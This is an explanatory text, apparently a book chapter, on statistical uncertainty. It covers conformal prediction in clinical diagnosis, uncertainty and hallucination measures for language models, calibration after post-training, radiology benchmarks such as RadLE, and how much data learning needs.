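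Having the minimum number of cases doesn't make the result dependable. The guarantee averages over all the calibration samples that the clinic might have drawn, but the clinic has only one. Once that sample is fixed, so is the threshold, and coverage over all future patients is some particular number that may lie above or below the target. Vladimir Vovk worked out how this number varies in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). If there are no ties, it follows a Beta distribution:

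$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(n+1-l,\; l), \qquad l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that with ties the Beta distribution is a lower bound. The last two columns of the table give the standard deviation of coverage between calibration samples, in percentage points.

| Target | Fewest cases for a useful set | Standard deviation, 100 cases | Standard deviation, 1,000 cases |
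|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 99% | 99 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

With 100 cases and a 90% target, actual coverage is below 90% for about 45% of calibration samples and below 85% for about 6%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest around 1,000 cases for most purposes, which usually keeps coverage between 88% and 92%. A clinic that can't collect that many can set a higher target instead. With 100 cases and a 95% target, coverage has a 98% chance of being at least 90%, but the prediction sets are larger.

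At a 99% target, the clinic's threshold would be the highest of its 100 scores. A single mislabelled scan, if the model was confident about it, could raise the threshold so much that nearly every patient got both answers.

### Averages that hide failures

The guarantee applies to *marginal coverage*, the average over all patients. Suppose the clinic's sets contain the correct answer for all 270 healthy patients in the test set, but for only 15 of the 30 who are ill. Coverage is 285 out of 300, which meets the 95% target, even though the sets omit the correct answer for half of the patients with the disease.

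The clinic could calibrate the answer "diseased" separately, using only the diseased calibration scans, but it has about 10 of those. That is just enough for a 90% target among ill patients, and the coverage achieved would have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. A 95% target needs 19 diseased scans. With only 10, the threshold would be infinite, so "diseased" would appear in every set and the model could never clear a patient as healthy.

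Marginal coverage also averages over patients who get a single answer and patients who get several. When there are only two possible answers, a set that contains both can't be wrong, so every set that misses the correct answer is either empty or a single answer. If 5% of all sets miss and half of the patients get single answers, up to 10% of those single answers, which a doctor is most likely to act on, are wrong.

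*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, an earlier study of prostate tissue, reports that conformal prediction reduced errors on atypical tissue from 44 (25%) to 3 (2%), but flagged 143 predictions (80%) as unreliable. Errors fell mainly because most cases were left to pathologists. If the 3 errors were among the about 36 predictions that remained, roughly 8% of those predictions were wrong.

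### No guarantee for each patient

A patient would rather have *conditional coverage*, a 95% chance that the set contains the right answer for someone with exactly their scan, age and history. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why no useful method can guarantee this without further assumptions. The basic theorem, from Vovk and from Lei and Wasserman, applies to numerical predictions. When inputs vary continuously, so that no exact value has a positive probability, any method that guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution of the data must produce intervals with infinite expected length at almost every input.

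This is because the clinic has almost certainly never seen another patient with exactly the same values. Similar patients help only if similar inputs lead to similar outcomes, and a method that has to work for every distribution can't rely on that. Outcomes might change abruptly at this patient's values, and no finite amount of data would rule that out. The theorem doesn't apply to an input such as blood group, which takes only a few values, because the clinic can collect enough patients with each blood group.

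Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker aim, 95% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude solution is to require 99.5% coverage overall. The sets then miss at most 0.5% of all patients, so even if every miss fell in one such group, they would miss at most 5% of that group. Barber and colleagues proved that, for continuous inputs, no method can do substantially better than this kind of solution. A 99.5% target needs at least 199 calibration cases, so with 100 cases the clinic would have to put every answer in every set.

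Useful guarantees are possible for a limited collection of groups chosen in advance, such as men under 25, if each has enough calibration cases. Other methods add an assumption about the data. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) mentions one that gets approximate coverage by assuming the scores follow a mixture of distributions. Any claim that a prediction set is "95% reliable for this patient" therefore depends on an assumption that the calibration data alone can't confirm.

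### When the patients change

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, because the score of a patient from the new scanner is no longer equally likely to have any rank among the old scores. Suppose 5% of correct answers scored above the threshold with the old scanner and 15% do with the new one. Coverage falls from 95% to 85%, but the threshold stays the same and the prediction sets don't show the drop.

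*Weighted conformal prediction* corrects for a change in the mix of inputs. Each calibration case gets a weight $r(x)$, which is how common its kind of input is now, relative to how common it was before. Suppose patients over 70 made up 20% of the calibration cases and now make up 40% of patients. Each older patient gets a weight of 2 and each younger one 0.75. For a new input $x$, calibration case $i$ has the share

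$$\frac{r(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} r(x_j) + r(x)},$$

and the threshold is the lowest score at which the shares of the cases up to that point add up to at least 95%. The new case's own share counts as an infinite score, which plays the role of the $+1$ in the ordinary rule.

The method assumes that the relationship between inputs and correct answers hasn't changed. If tumours on the new scanner's images look the way healthy tissue used to look, reweighting old scans will not help. It also assumes the weights are right. In practice, developers estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, which needs new scans but no new labels. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* that this works for inputs with a few variables but becomes unreliable for complicated ones such as text. Large shifts can also make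 the prediction set include every answer. This happens, for example, if the calibration weights add up to 100 and a new patient's weight is 6, because that patient's share is 6/106, or 5.7%, and the other shares add up to less than the required 95%.

Another version uses fixed weights that favour the calibration cases thought most similar to the new one. It works with any kind of shift, but coverage can fall short by an amount that depends on how far the calibration and new distributions differ. Developers can't measure that difference without labels for the new cases.

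*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, instead adjusts the target as outcomes arrive. Let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the set for case $t$ missed and 0 if it didn't. The miss rate for the next case is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is a small step size. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers the permitted rate from 5% to 4.05%, so the next set tends to be larger. A success raises it to only 5.05%. Adding up these steps over $T$ cases gives

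$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

The numerator can't grow without limit. Once the permitted rate drops below zero, the sets include every answer, so there are no misses and the permitted rate rises again. The long-run miss rate therefore approaches the target for any sequence of cases, exchangeable or not.

However, the method needs the true outcome of each case, preferably soon. After a year at 20 outcomes a week, or 1,040 in all, the formula guarantees only that the clinic's average coverage is within about 9 percentage points of the target, though it would usually be closer. A larger step tightens this bound but makes the sets swing between too small and uselessly large. The guarantee also applies only to the average over time, so it can hold even if coverage is too low for a month and then too high for several.

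### TRUECAM

Conformal prediction also fails when none of the model's possible answers is correct. In *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed TRUECAM to handle both this problem and ordinary uncertainty. TRUECAM is software that wraps around an existing classifier that distinguishes two types of lung cancer on microscope slides. The study appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* on 23 June 2026, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The figures here come from the preprint and may differ from those in the journal.

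TRUECAM has three parts. The first is SNGP, a distance-based method for estimating uncertainty, which helps detect slides that don't belong. The second is a filter that discards ambiguous regions of each slide. Software cuts a slide into hundreds or thousands of small tiles, many of which show only normal tissue. Zhang and colleagues sorted the training tiles into three clusters, one for each cancer type and one in which neither type had a clear majority, and removed the mixed cluster, which contained two thirds of the tiles. The third part, conformal prediction, returns a set containing one cancer type or both, and a set with both counts as an abstention.

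The main tests used 941 lung slides from one American collection and 1,306 from another. Zhang and colleagues trained each model 20 times and repeated the conformal step 500 times for each trained model. With Inception-v3, an established image network, and a 95% target, TRUECAM abstained on about 15 patients in the first collection and reduced misclassified patients from 14 to fewer than 4. Without conformal prediction, the SNGP version misclassified about one in eight patients. With it and a 99% target, only 1.9% of the single answers were wrong.

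Filtering improved patient-level accuracy by 2.8% in the first collection and 8.1% in the second, while discarding the same number of tiles at random lowered it. SNGP alone raised patient-level accuracy in the first collection from 84.3% to 87.5%. SNGP did better here than in Hofman and colleagues' benchmark, but this result comes from a single task and from the team that built the wrapper.

Zhang and colleagues tested out-of-scope inputs by mixing lung cancer patients with an equal number of patients who had other cancers, such as bladder cancer. Without a detector, coverage fell to 47.8% against a target of 95%. A drop of about this size is expected, since half of the patients had no correct answer available and the other half had coverage near 95%.

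TRUECAM's detector had an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.876 for the ordinary network, but catching 99% of out-of-scope patients meant rejecting 39% of lung cancer patients. The wrapper therefore tolerates some missed detections and adds *conformal risk control*, which extends the conformal method from limiting how often sets omit the true label to limiting other measures of loss. The sets grow as out-of-scope inputs become more common. Zhang and colleagues report coverage close to 95% over a wide range of mixtures of in-scope and out-of-scope patients. For a bladder tumour, though, a set with both lung cancer types is useful only because it sends the slide to a pathologist.

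The wrapper also worked with newer pathology models trained on large and varied collections of slides. These models made fewer errors to begin with and needed fewer abstentions. For the journal version, the team added slides from a hospital in Hong Kong and tissue from organs including the breast, brain and kidney, according to *New Framework Renders AI Trustworthy for Cancer Subtyping*, a university press release republished by Technology Networks. These tests broaden the evidence for the wrapper, but its guarantee still depends on how well the detector recognises kinds of slide absent from the tests.

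### Language models and the meaning of "correct"

Conformal prediction applies directly to a language model that answers multiple-choice questions, because the possible answers form a short list. The main difficulty is that users' questions differ from the calibration questions. Lin and colleagues use a separate model to turn each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then estimate the weights from those numbers. They also replace the new question's own weight with the largest weight among the calibration questions, so that an unusual question can't make the set include every answer. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, coverage was more reliable than with the standard method, especially when the calibration and test subjects differed greatly.

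A language model's scores can also change when a user rewords the question, so a weak answer may enter the set because it happened to score well with one wording. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) scores the answers several times, for instance with different wordings, and favours those that consistently rank near the top. Averaging the scores would discard the information about how much they vary. Coverage stays at the target because the method treats consistency as just another score, and the sets become smaller when the variation is informative.

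Free text is harder because a correct answer can be phrased in countless ways. Some developers sample many answers from the model and build the set from those, but the set can't contain a correct answer if the model never produced one. If a correct answer appears among the samples for only 80% of questions, no threshold can achieve 90% coverage. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, add that other methods redefine "correct", for instance as consistent in meaning with a reference answer. Such a definition may accept incomplete or misleading answers, and a set containing only those answers can then satisfy the guarantee.

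Xu and colleagues drop the set and decide only whether the model should answer. It abstains when its uncertainty score is above a threshold chosen so that it answers a share $1-\alpha$ of questions. If $c$ of the $n$ calibration answers were correct, and the threshold keeps at least a share $1-\beta$ of correct answers, their bound is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answered}) \;\ge\; \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+1/(n+1)}\cdot\frac{c}{n}.$$

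Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 calibration questions right, and the threshold keeps half of all answers, including 70% of the correct ones. The bound is then about 82%. But the proof assumes that the model's true accuracy equals the observed 60%, and 100 questions are too few to establish that. If the true accuracy is 55%, the same formula gives about 76%. For small samples, the result is therefore an estimate rather than a strict guarantee. In tests on six datasets, the method's answers were correct 75% of the time on average, the best result among the methods compared.

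Because labels are expensive, some developers try to manage without them. *Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calibrates on how closely a model's answers agree with one another. Its basic guarantee is that a new answer will fall within the range of typical answers, not that it will be true. It also uses past batches of answers, graded by how closely their text resembles reference answers, to choose how strictly to filter new ones. High similarity doesn't make an answer right, because two sentences that give different years for the same event can be almost identical as text. If a model gives the same false answer every time, that answer is typical and passes the filter.

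## Confidence and error in language models

Suppose a doctor at the clinic asks a language model what year a drug came onto the market, and the model answers "1998". The model has computed a probability for this answer, as the scan classifier did for "diseased". However, this is the probability that the model would produce those words, which can be very different from the probability that 1998 is the right year.

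### Why a probable sentence need not be true

A language model writes its answer one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, based on the question $x$ and the text so far. The probability of a whole answer $y$ with $L$ tokens is the product of these:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} P(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x).$$

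*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) contrasts language models with classifiers, which divide their probability among a short, fixed list of labels. A language model divides its probability among an almost unlimited number of texts, many of which mean the same thing. If it gives a probability of 0.4 to "1998", 0.2 to "In 1998" and 0.1 to "It came out in 1998", the claim has a probability of 0.7, although no single wording has more than 0.4. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities, even when they are just as true. If each token has a probability of 0.95, an answer of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.36, and an answer of 40 tokens has a probability of 0.13.

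Adding up the probabilities of different wordings still doesn't give the probability that an answer is correct, because a model's initial training fits its probabilities to how often things appear in text. If most web pages about the drug repeat the same wrong year, a model that has learned this text perfectly will give that year a high probability. A correct answer can also get a low probability when a question has many right answers. For example, a model asked to name a French city might give Lyon a probability of only 5%.

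### Token probabilities and stated confidence

The estimators that need the least computation reuse the token probabilities the model has already produced. Developers average the logarithms of these probabilities over the tokens to remove the effect of length. *Perplexity*, a common measure, is the exponential of the negative of this average, so a higher perplexity means more uncertainty.

This average can hide a low probability for the one token that matters. Suppose a 20-token sentence contains the year, which has a probability of 0.2, and 19 other tokens with a probability of 0.99 each. The geometric mean probability per token is still 0.91. Kang and colleagues describe methods that give more weight to the tokens that answer the question. All of these methods need the token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

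Any user can instead ask the model how confident it is, in words or as a number. In a related method, the model judges whether its own earlier answer is true. But the confidence a model states is also generated text, and it may not be calibrated. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) tested stated uncertainty on general-knowledge questions with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.52, meaning that the model gave a wrong answer a higher uncertainty than a right one only 52% of the time. The AUROC rose to 0.66 when the model reasoned about its uncertainty before stating it.

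### Agreement between answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Language models normally pick each token at random according to its probability, so repeated answers can differ. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, first groups the answers by meaning, so that differences in wording don't count as disagreement. A second, smaller language model usually does the grouping by checking whether one answer implies another. If a share $p_i$ of the answers falls into group $i$, the semantic entropy is

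$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Suppose the doctor's question gets ten answers, of which seven mean 1998, two mean 1996 and one means 2001. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

$$H = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.$$

The unit is the *nat*, which replaces the bit when the logarithm is natural. A simpler measure, Deg, is one minus the average similarity between pairs of answers. If answers in the same group count as fully similar and answers in different groups as completely different, Deg is the probability that two answers drawn at random with replacement come from different groups.

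| Sizes of the meaning groups | Semantic entropy (nats) | Chance that two answers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| ten groups of 1 | 2.30 | 0.90 |

The measures rank the middle rows in opposite order. Semantic entropy is higher for the 7-2-1 split because it has three groups, while the chance of disagreement is higher for the even split. Definitions of semantic entropy also differ. One formula in Kang and colleagues' survey weights every group equally, which would raise the 7-2-1 split's entropy from 0.80 to 1.42. A threshold tuned for one formula therefore does not work for the other.

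The top row shows the main weakness of all these measures. Repeated sampling measures how consistent the model's answers are, so it can miss an error that the model repeats. If the model answers "1996" ten times and the right year is 1998, the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be for ten correct answers. Deep ensembles have the same problem when their members share a mistake, but it is worse here because all ten answers come from a single set of parameters.

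Ten samples can also agree by chance. A model that gives a different answer 5% of the time will still give the same answer in all ten samples in 60% of cases. Lowering the sampling temperature makes the answers agree more often without adding any knowledge. But if a question asks for any city in France, ten different answers would have the maximum entropy even if all of them were correct.

Semantic entropy is also a score for the question, not the answer the doctor sees. In the 7-2-1 example it is 0.80 whether the service shows her 1998 or 2001. To distinguish these answers, the clinic could use the share of samples that agree with the displayed answer, which is 0.7 for 1998 and 0.1 for 2001.

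### Classifiers on internal activations

While a language model writes, its layers compute long lists of numbers called *activations*. Kang and colleagues explain that activations for true and false answers often lie in different regions, so developers can train a small classifier to tell them apart. Developers label a set of answers as right or wrong and use the activations as the classifier's inputs. Other versions use attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones.

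Because the labels record whether answers were right, such a classifier could in principle catch an error that the model repeats every time, which no measure of agreement can do. It also needs only one answer per question. Its weakness is that it needs labels. Kang and colleagues report that trained methods tend to perform strongly but may not transfer to a new subject or another model, while methods without training are generally more robust to distribution shift. A classifier trained on trivia questions may have learned to recognize doubtful trivia answers, which may not help it judge answers about drug doses. Most commercial services also wouldn't let the clinic see the activations.

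### How the estimators compare

Ou and colleagues compared 21 estimators on general-knowledge questions, school mathematics and programming tasks. They used four small open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and a much larger one, DeepSeek-V3. Deg and a related agreement measure did best overall on ranking, calibration and abstention. When the small models answered without writing out any reasoning, the plain probability of the whole answer came next, ahead of the methods in which a model judges itself. This is probably partly because short answers can be worded in fewer ways.

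The overall ranking hides large differences between tasks. These are the AUROCs for the smaller of the two Qwen3 models in the comparison, which has 1.7 billion parameters:

| Estimator | General knowledge | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| BSDetector (agreement plus self-judgement) | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Deg | 0.70 | 0.55 |

On the mathematics problems, 14 of the 16 methods tested on that model without written reasoning had an AUROC below 0.5, so they tended to rank right answers as more doubtful than wrong ones. These estimates were noisy, but a developer who had tested only on trivia would not have seen the failure. Self-judgement worked better in the larger models of each family, so results for models this small may understate what current leading models can do. Ou and colleagues also found that larger models had lower uncertainty scores, which is an improvement only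 if their errors fall correspondingly.

### Facts that appear only once

An AI *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucinations to how models learn from text and how developers test them.

The argument about learning concerns *base models*, which are trained only to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Any base model can do this task by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. They test the easier task on a set of statements of which half are valid and half are random errors. They prove that, apart from some correction terms, the model's rate of false statements when writing is at least twice its error rate on this test. If a person's birthday appears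 nowhere in the training text, the model can only guess whether a given date is correct, so it is wrong half the time. Doubling that rate gives 100%, so nearly every birthday the model states for such people will be false.

To estimate how many such gaps a model has, Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing. If many of the facts in a sample appear exactly once, then many others probably don't appear at all. The *singleton rate*, $sr$, is the share of the training examples whose fact appears only once. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which no pattern can predict, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

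$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $E$ is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for a birthday) and $N$ is the number of training examples. The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text.

If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a base model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms are small only for large datasets. With 100 million examples and $\delta = 0$, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18%, but with 1 million it is less than 8%. These figures also assume that people ask about the same mix of subjects as the training text contains. Users who mostly ask about famous people will see fewer errors.

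A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because such a model would imitate the text very poorly, so its $\delta$ would be large and the bound would be meaningless. The bound therefore doesn't show that every language model must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover and decline the rest. Ordinary training, however, keeps $\delta$ small. If a model gave its likelier statements too much probability in total, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the training loss, so training should already have done it.

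Language models also make errors for reasons other than missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" instead of individual letters. A related model that spelled the word out step by step got the right count, so the problem was the method, not a lack of data.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers train base models further to make them useful and more truthful, a stage called *post-training*. Kalai and colleagues argue that false answers persist after this stage because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined graded this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for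 admitting uncertainty.

They propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model has a probability $c$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $c > t$. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. At 90% this is the same rule as the clinic's earlier one, in which a wrong answer cost ten times as much as a referral, expressed in different units.

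Two hypothetical models have each learned the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions. On the other 300, one abstains and the other guesses and gets one in five right.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score at $t = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 700 | 0 | 300 | 700 | 700 |
| Guesses | 760 | 240 | 0 | 760 | 40 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school examinations use them. Kalai and colleagues add that test designers should state the confidence threshold openly and build it into the main tests that developers already compete on. A separate test for hallucinations would have little influence if every other test still rewarded guessing. They also argue that web search reduces errors but doesn't solve the problem, because the usual grading still favours a guess when a search finds nothing useful.

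The proposal has limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. Grading a biography as "right", "wrong" or "I don't know" does not distinguish one small slip from ten serious falsehoods. The rule also checks only whether the model's confidence is above or below the threshold. At $t = 0.75$, it does not reward a model for distinguishing between an answer it is 76% sure of and one it is 99% sure of, so testers would need several thresholds to check calibration in any detail. High thresholds can also discourage useful answers. At $t = 0.9$, a model that is 85% sure should decline, although a doctor who intends to check the answer might prefer to have it.

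A more basic objection is that Kalai and colleagues base their argument about tests on incentives and don't report an experiment in which new grading made models more truthful. Developers choose their own training rewards, which don't have to copy public tests, so they could penalise false answers now. Better incentives also can't give a model information it lacks. A model that is 95% sure of a false date will answer at any of the thresholds above and lose the points.

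### What post-training does to calibration

A base model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers can be well calibrated. OpenAI showed this for GPT-4 in 2023, and also showed that calibration was worse after post-training. One explanation is that the original training objective is the log score, a proper scoring rule, and that reinforcement learning replaces it with rewards that need not be proper. *Reinforcement learning* makes a model more likely to produce outputs with high rewards. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, keeping some probability on the alternatives earns no reward.

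The GPT-4 chart covers a single old model and only the answer letters A to D, so it can't show how current post-training affects free text. The stated confidence of newer models can also be poorly calibrated. In Jenane and colleagues' tests, the Qwen model, which had already been through post-training, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 42%. That figure measures confidence stated in text, not token probabilities, so it doesn't show that post-training caused the poor calibration.

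Developers can include calibration in the reward. If $u$ is the model's stated probability that its answer is wrong, and $z$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a reward based on the Brier score is

$$1 - (u - z)^2.$$

Damani and colleagues used this approach in 2025, training all of the model's parameters. In theory this rewards honest probabilities, because the Brier score is proper. But each training answer is only marked right or wrong, which is a very noisy signal of how doubtful the answer was.

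Jenane and colleagues tried to give the model a smoother target. They sampled several answers to each training question and measured how widely their meanings varied. Using labelled examples, they fitted a two-constant curve that converts this variation into a probability of error. They then used reinforcement learning to bring the model's stated uncertainty close to that probability. They trained this step separately from the answers, so it could not make the answers worse. The trained model needs one extra response to state its uncertainty, whereas semantic entropy needs many.

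They trained on general-knowledge questions and tested on new questions of that kind and on school mathematics.

| Method | General knowledge, ECE / AUROC | Mathematics, ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 42.0% / 0.52 | 32.2% / 0.54 |
| Reasoning about uncertainty first | 34.2% / 0.66 | 22.3% / 0.62 |
| Brier reward | 15.7% / 0.83 | 33.3% / 0.67 |
| Reward based on varied answers | 7.2% / 0.82 | 3.2% / 0.67 |

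Both kinds of training made the stated uncertainty much better at identifying errors on familiar questions. The new reward's advantage is in calibration, especially on mathematics, where the Brier reward gave no improvement. Jenane and colleagues produced the Brier row with their own version, training only a small set of added parameters, so it does not test Damani and colleagues' model.

On mathematics, the model's average confidence was about right, with an ECE of 3.2%, but a user would still struggle to tell which solutions to check. The AUROC was only 0.67, which means that when a wrong answer was compared with a right one, the wrong answer had the lower stated uncertainty about a third of the time.

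The target also comes from agreement between answers, so it can't single out errors that the model repeats consistently. The fitted curve reduces this problem. If 10% of unanimous answers in the labelled data are wrong, a unanimous answer gets an error probability of about 10% instead of zero. This is correct on average, but false unanimous answers get the same 10% as true ones. The experiment also used only one fairly small model, and another language model judged which answers were right.

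### Radiologists and language models on the same cases

In September 2025, researchers at Ashoka University in India tested language models that accept images against radiologists on 50 difficult scans. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reports an accuracy of 83% for four qualified radiologists, 45% for four trainees and 30% for GPT-5, the best model. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) found in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's new model scored 51% on the same cases, or 57% on average over three runs with a setting for longer reasoning.

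The first version of RadLE measured only accuracy. RadLE 2.0, from July 2026, also tests whether a model can recognise when to leave a case to a radiologist. The team has announced a full scientific paper, but these details come from a press report, The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. For each of the test's 200 cases, the model either gives a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4 or answers "I don't know". A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

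The radiologists scored 988.7 points out of a possible 2,000. The best of the 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the radiologists' accuracy, but it scored at most 758, at least 230 points below them. Because their accuracies were so close, the gap must come largely from Gemini being confident in wrong answers or not confident enough in right ones. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on a third index, which measures how well a model hands doubtful cases to a person. A hospital choosing by accuracy alone would therefore have picked a different model from one prioritizing safe referral.

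According to the research team, several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The medical models' training had evidently not taught them when to decline.

Models that behave very differently can get the same score. The maximum is 10 points per case, so a model that answered every case with full confidence and got 138 right and 62 wrong would score 760. A model that answered only 76 cases, all correctly, and declined the other 124 would also score 760. The clinic could act on the second model's answers without checking them, but would need to check the first model's.

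If gains and losses match at every confidence level, as The Decoder's description suggests, the scoring rule also rewards a model for exaggerating its confidence when it is more than 50% sure. A model that is 60% sure would gain 0.2 times its stake on average, so it would do best by claiming the highest confidence. The rule discourages answers that are more likely wrong than right, but it is much more lenient than a rule with a 90% threshold, under which one wrong answer would cancel nine right ones.

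The team chose unusually hard cases for the first version, and even the radiologists scored less than half the maximum on such cases in the second. Neither version shows how often a model would be confidently wrong about the clinic's ordinary patients, most of whom are healthy.

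## Learning from few examples

Many different rules would fit the clinic's 300 training scans. To choose among them, a learning method has to assume something that isn't in the data.

Suppose doctors record three yes-or-no symptoms, which makes eight kinds of patient. A rule assigns "ill" or "healthy" to each kind, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. After the doctors have seen five kinds of patient, $2^3 = 8$ rules still fit. For each unseen kind, four of these rules predict illness and four predict health, so the examples give no reason to prefer either answer. With ten symptoms there are 1,024 kinds of patient, and seeing 300 patients, each of a different kind, would still leave $2^{724}$ rules.

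If we assume that the disease depends on the presence or absence of a single symptom, only six of the 256 rules remain, and three well-chosen patients are enough to identify the right one. But if the disease requires two symptoms together, the assumption excludes the correct rule.

### How many examples a guarantee requires

Learning theory can put a number on this. Suppose a developer considers a finite set $H$ of $|H|$ rules, one of which is never wrong, and picks any rule that fits all $n$ independent training examples. A rule with a true error rate above $\varepsilon$ fits all of them with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. There are at most $|H|$ such rules, so the probability that any of them fits is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon n}$. To keep this below a chosen risk of failure $\delta$, the developer needs

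$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $2^{20}$ rules (about a million), an error rate of at most 5% and 95% confidence, this is (13.86 + 3.00)/0.05 = 337.2, so the developer needs 338 examples. Doubling the number of rules adds about 14 examples, but halving the permitted error rate doubles the number needed.

Dropping the assumption that one rule is perfect greatly increases the number of examples needed. A standard bound then requires $(\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta))/(2\varepsilon^2)$ examples to ensure that every rule's training error is within $\varepsilon$ of its true error. For the same million rules, with a 5% tolerance and 95% confidence, that is 3,511 examples.

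Such bounds are usually too loose to be useful for neural networks. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ settings, so the first formula requires about 444 million examples. Networks of this size often predict well after training on tens of thousands. The bound covers every setting, including those that training would almost never reach, and it counts settings separately even when they give the same predictions. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that standard image networks could memorise random labels. A bound that covers everything such a network could learn must allow for this memorising, so it can't explain why the same network predicts well on new images after training on real labels.

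The first bound can be refined by giving each rule a weight $P(h)$ before anyone sees the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. For a rule that fits all the examples, $\ln(1/P(h))$ replaces $\ln|H|$. At 5% error and 95% confidence, a rule with a weight of 1/8 needs 102 examples, while a rule with a weight of $2^{-40}$ needs 615. The guarantee holds even if the weights are badly chosen, but a developer needs more data to justify the correct rule if its weight is tiny.

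### Priors, physical laws and pretrained models

An explicit prior can work like a set of imaginary examples added to the data. Suppose the clinic opens a second branch, and 3 of its first 10 patients are ill. If the clinic gives its earlier experience the weight of 100 patients, 10 of them ill, the combined estimate is 13 out of 110, or 12%, instead of the 30% from the new patients alone. The combined estimate is probably better if the branch has similar patients. But if the true rate there is 30%, the prior keeps the estimate too low for a long time. After 100 patients, 30 of them ill, the estimate is still only 20%.

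Requiring a model to obey a physical law excludes every rule that violates it. To predict how far a stone falls in a given time, an engineer could fit a polynomial of degree five, which has six unknown coefficients. The law $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$ leaves only $g$ unknown, so one accurate measurement is enough. Developers can also apply a law less strictly, by adding a penalty to a network's loss when its predictions violate a known equation. In both cases, the law has to suit the problem. This one ignores air resistance, so a model that must obey it will mispredict how feathers fall, even with many observations of them.

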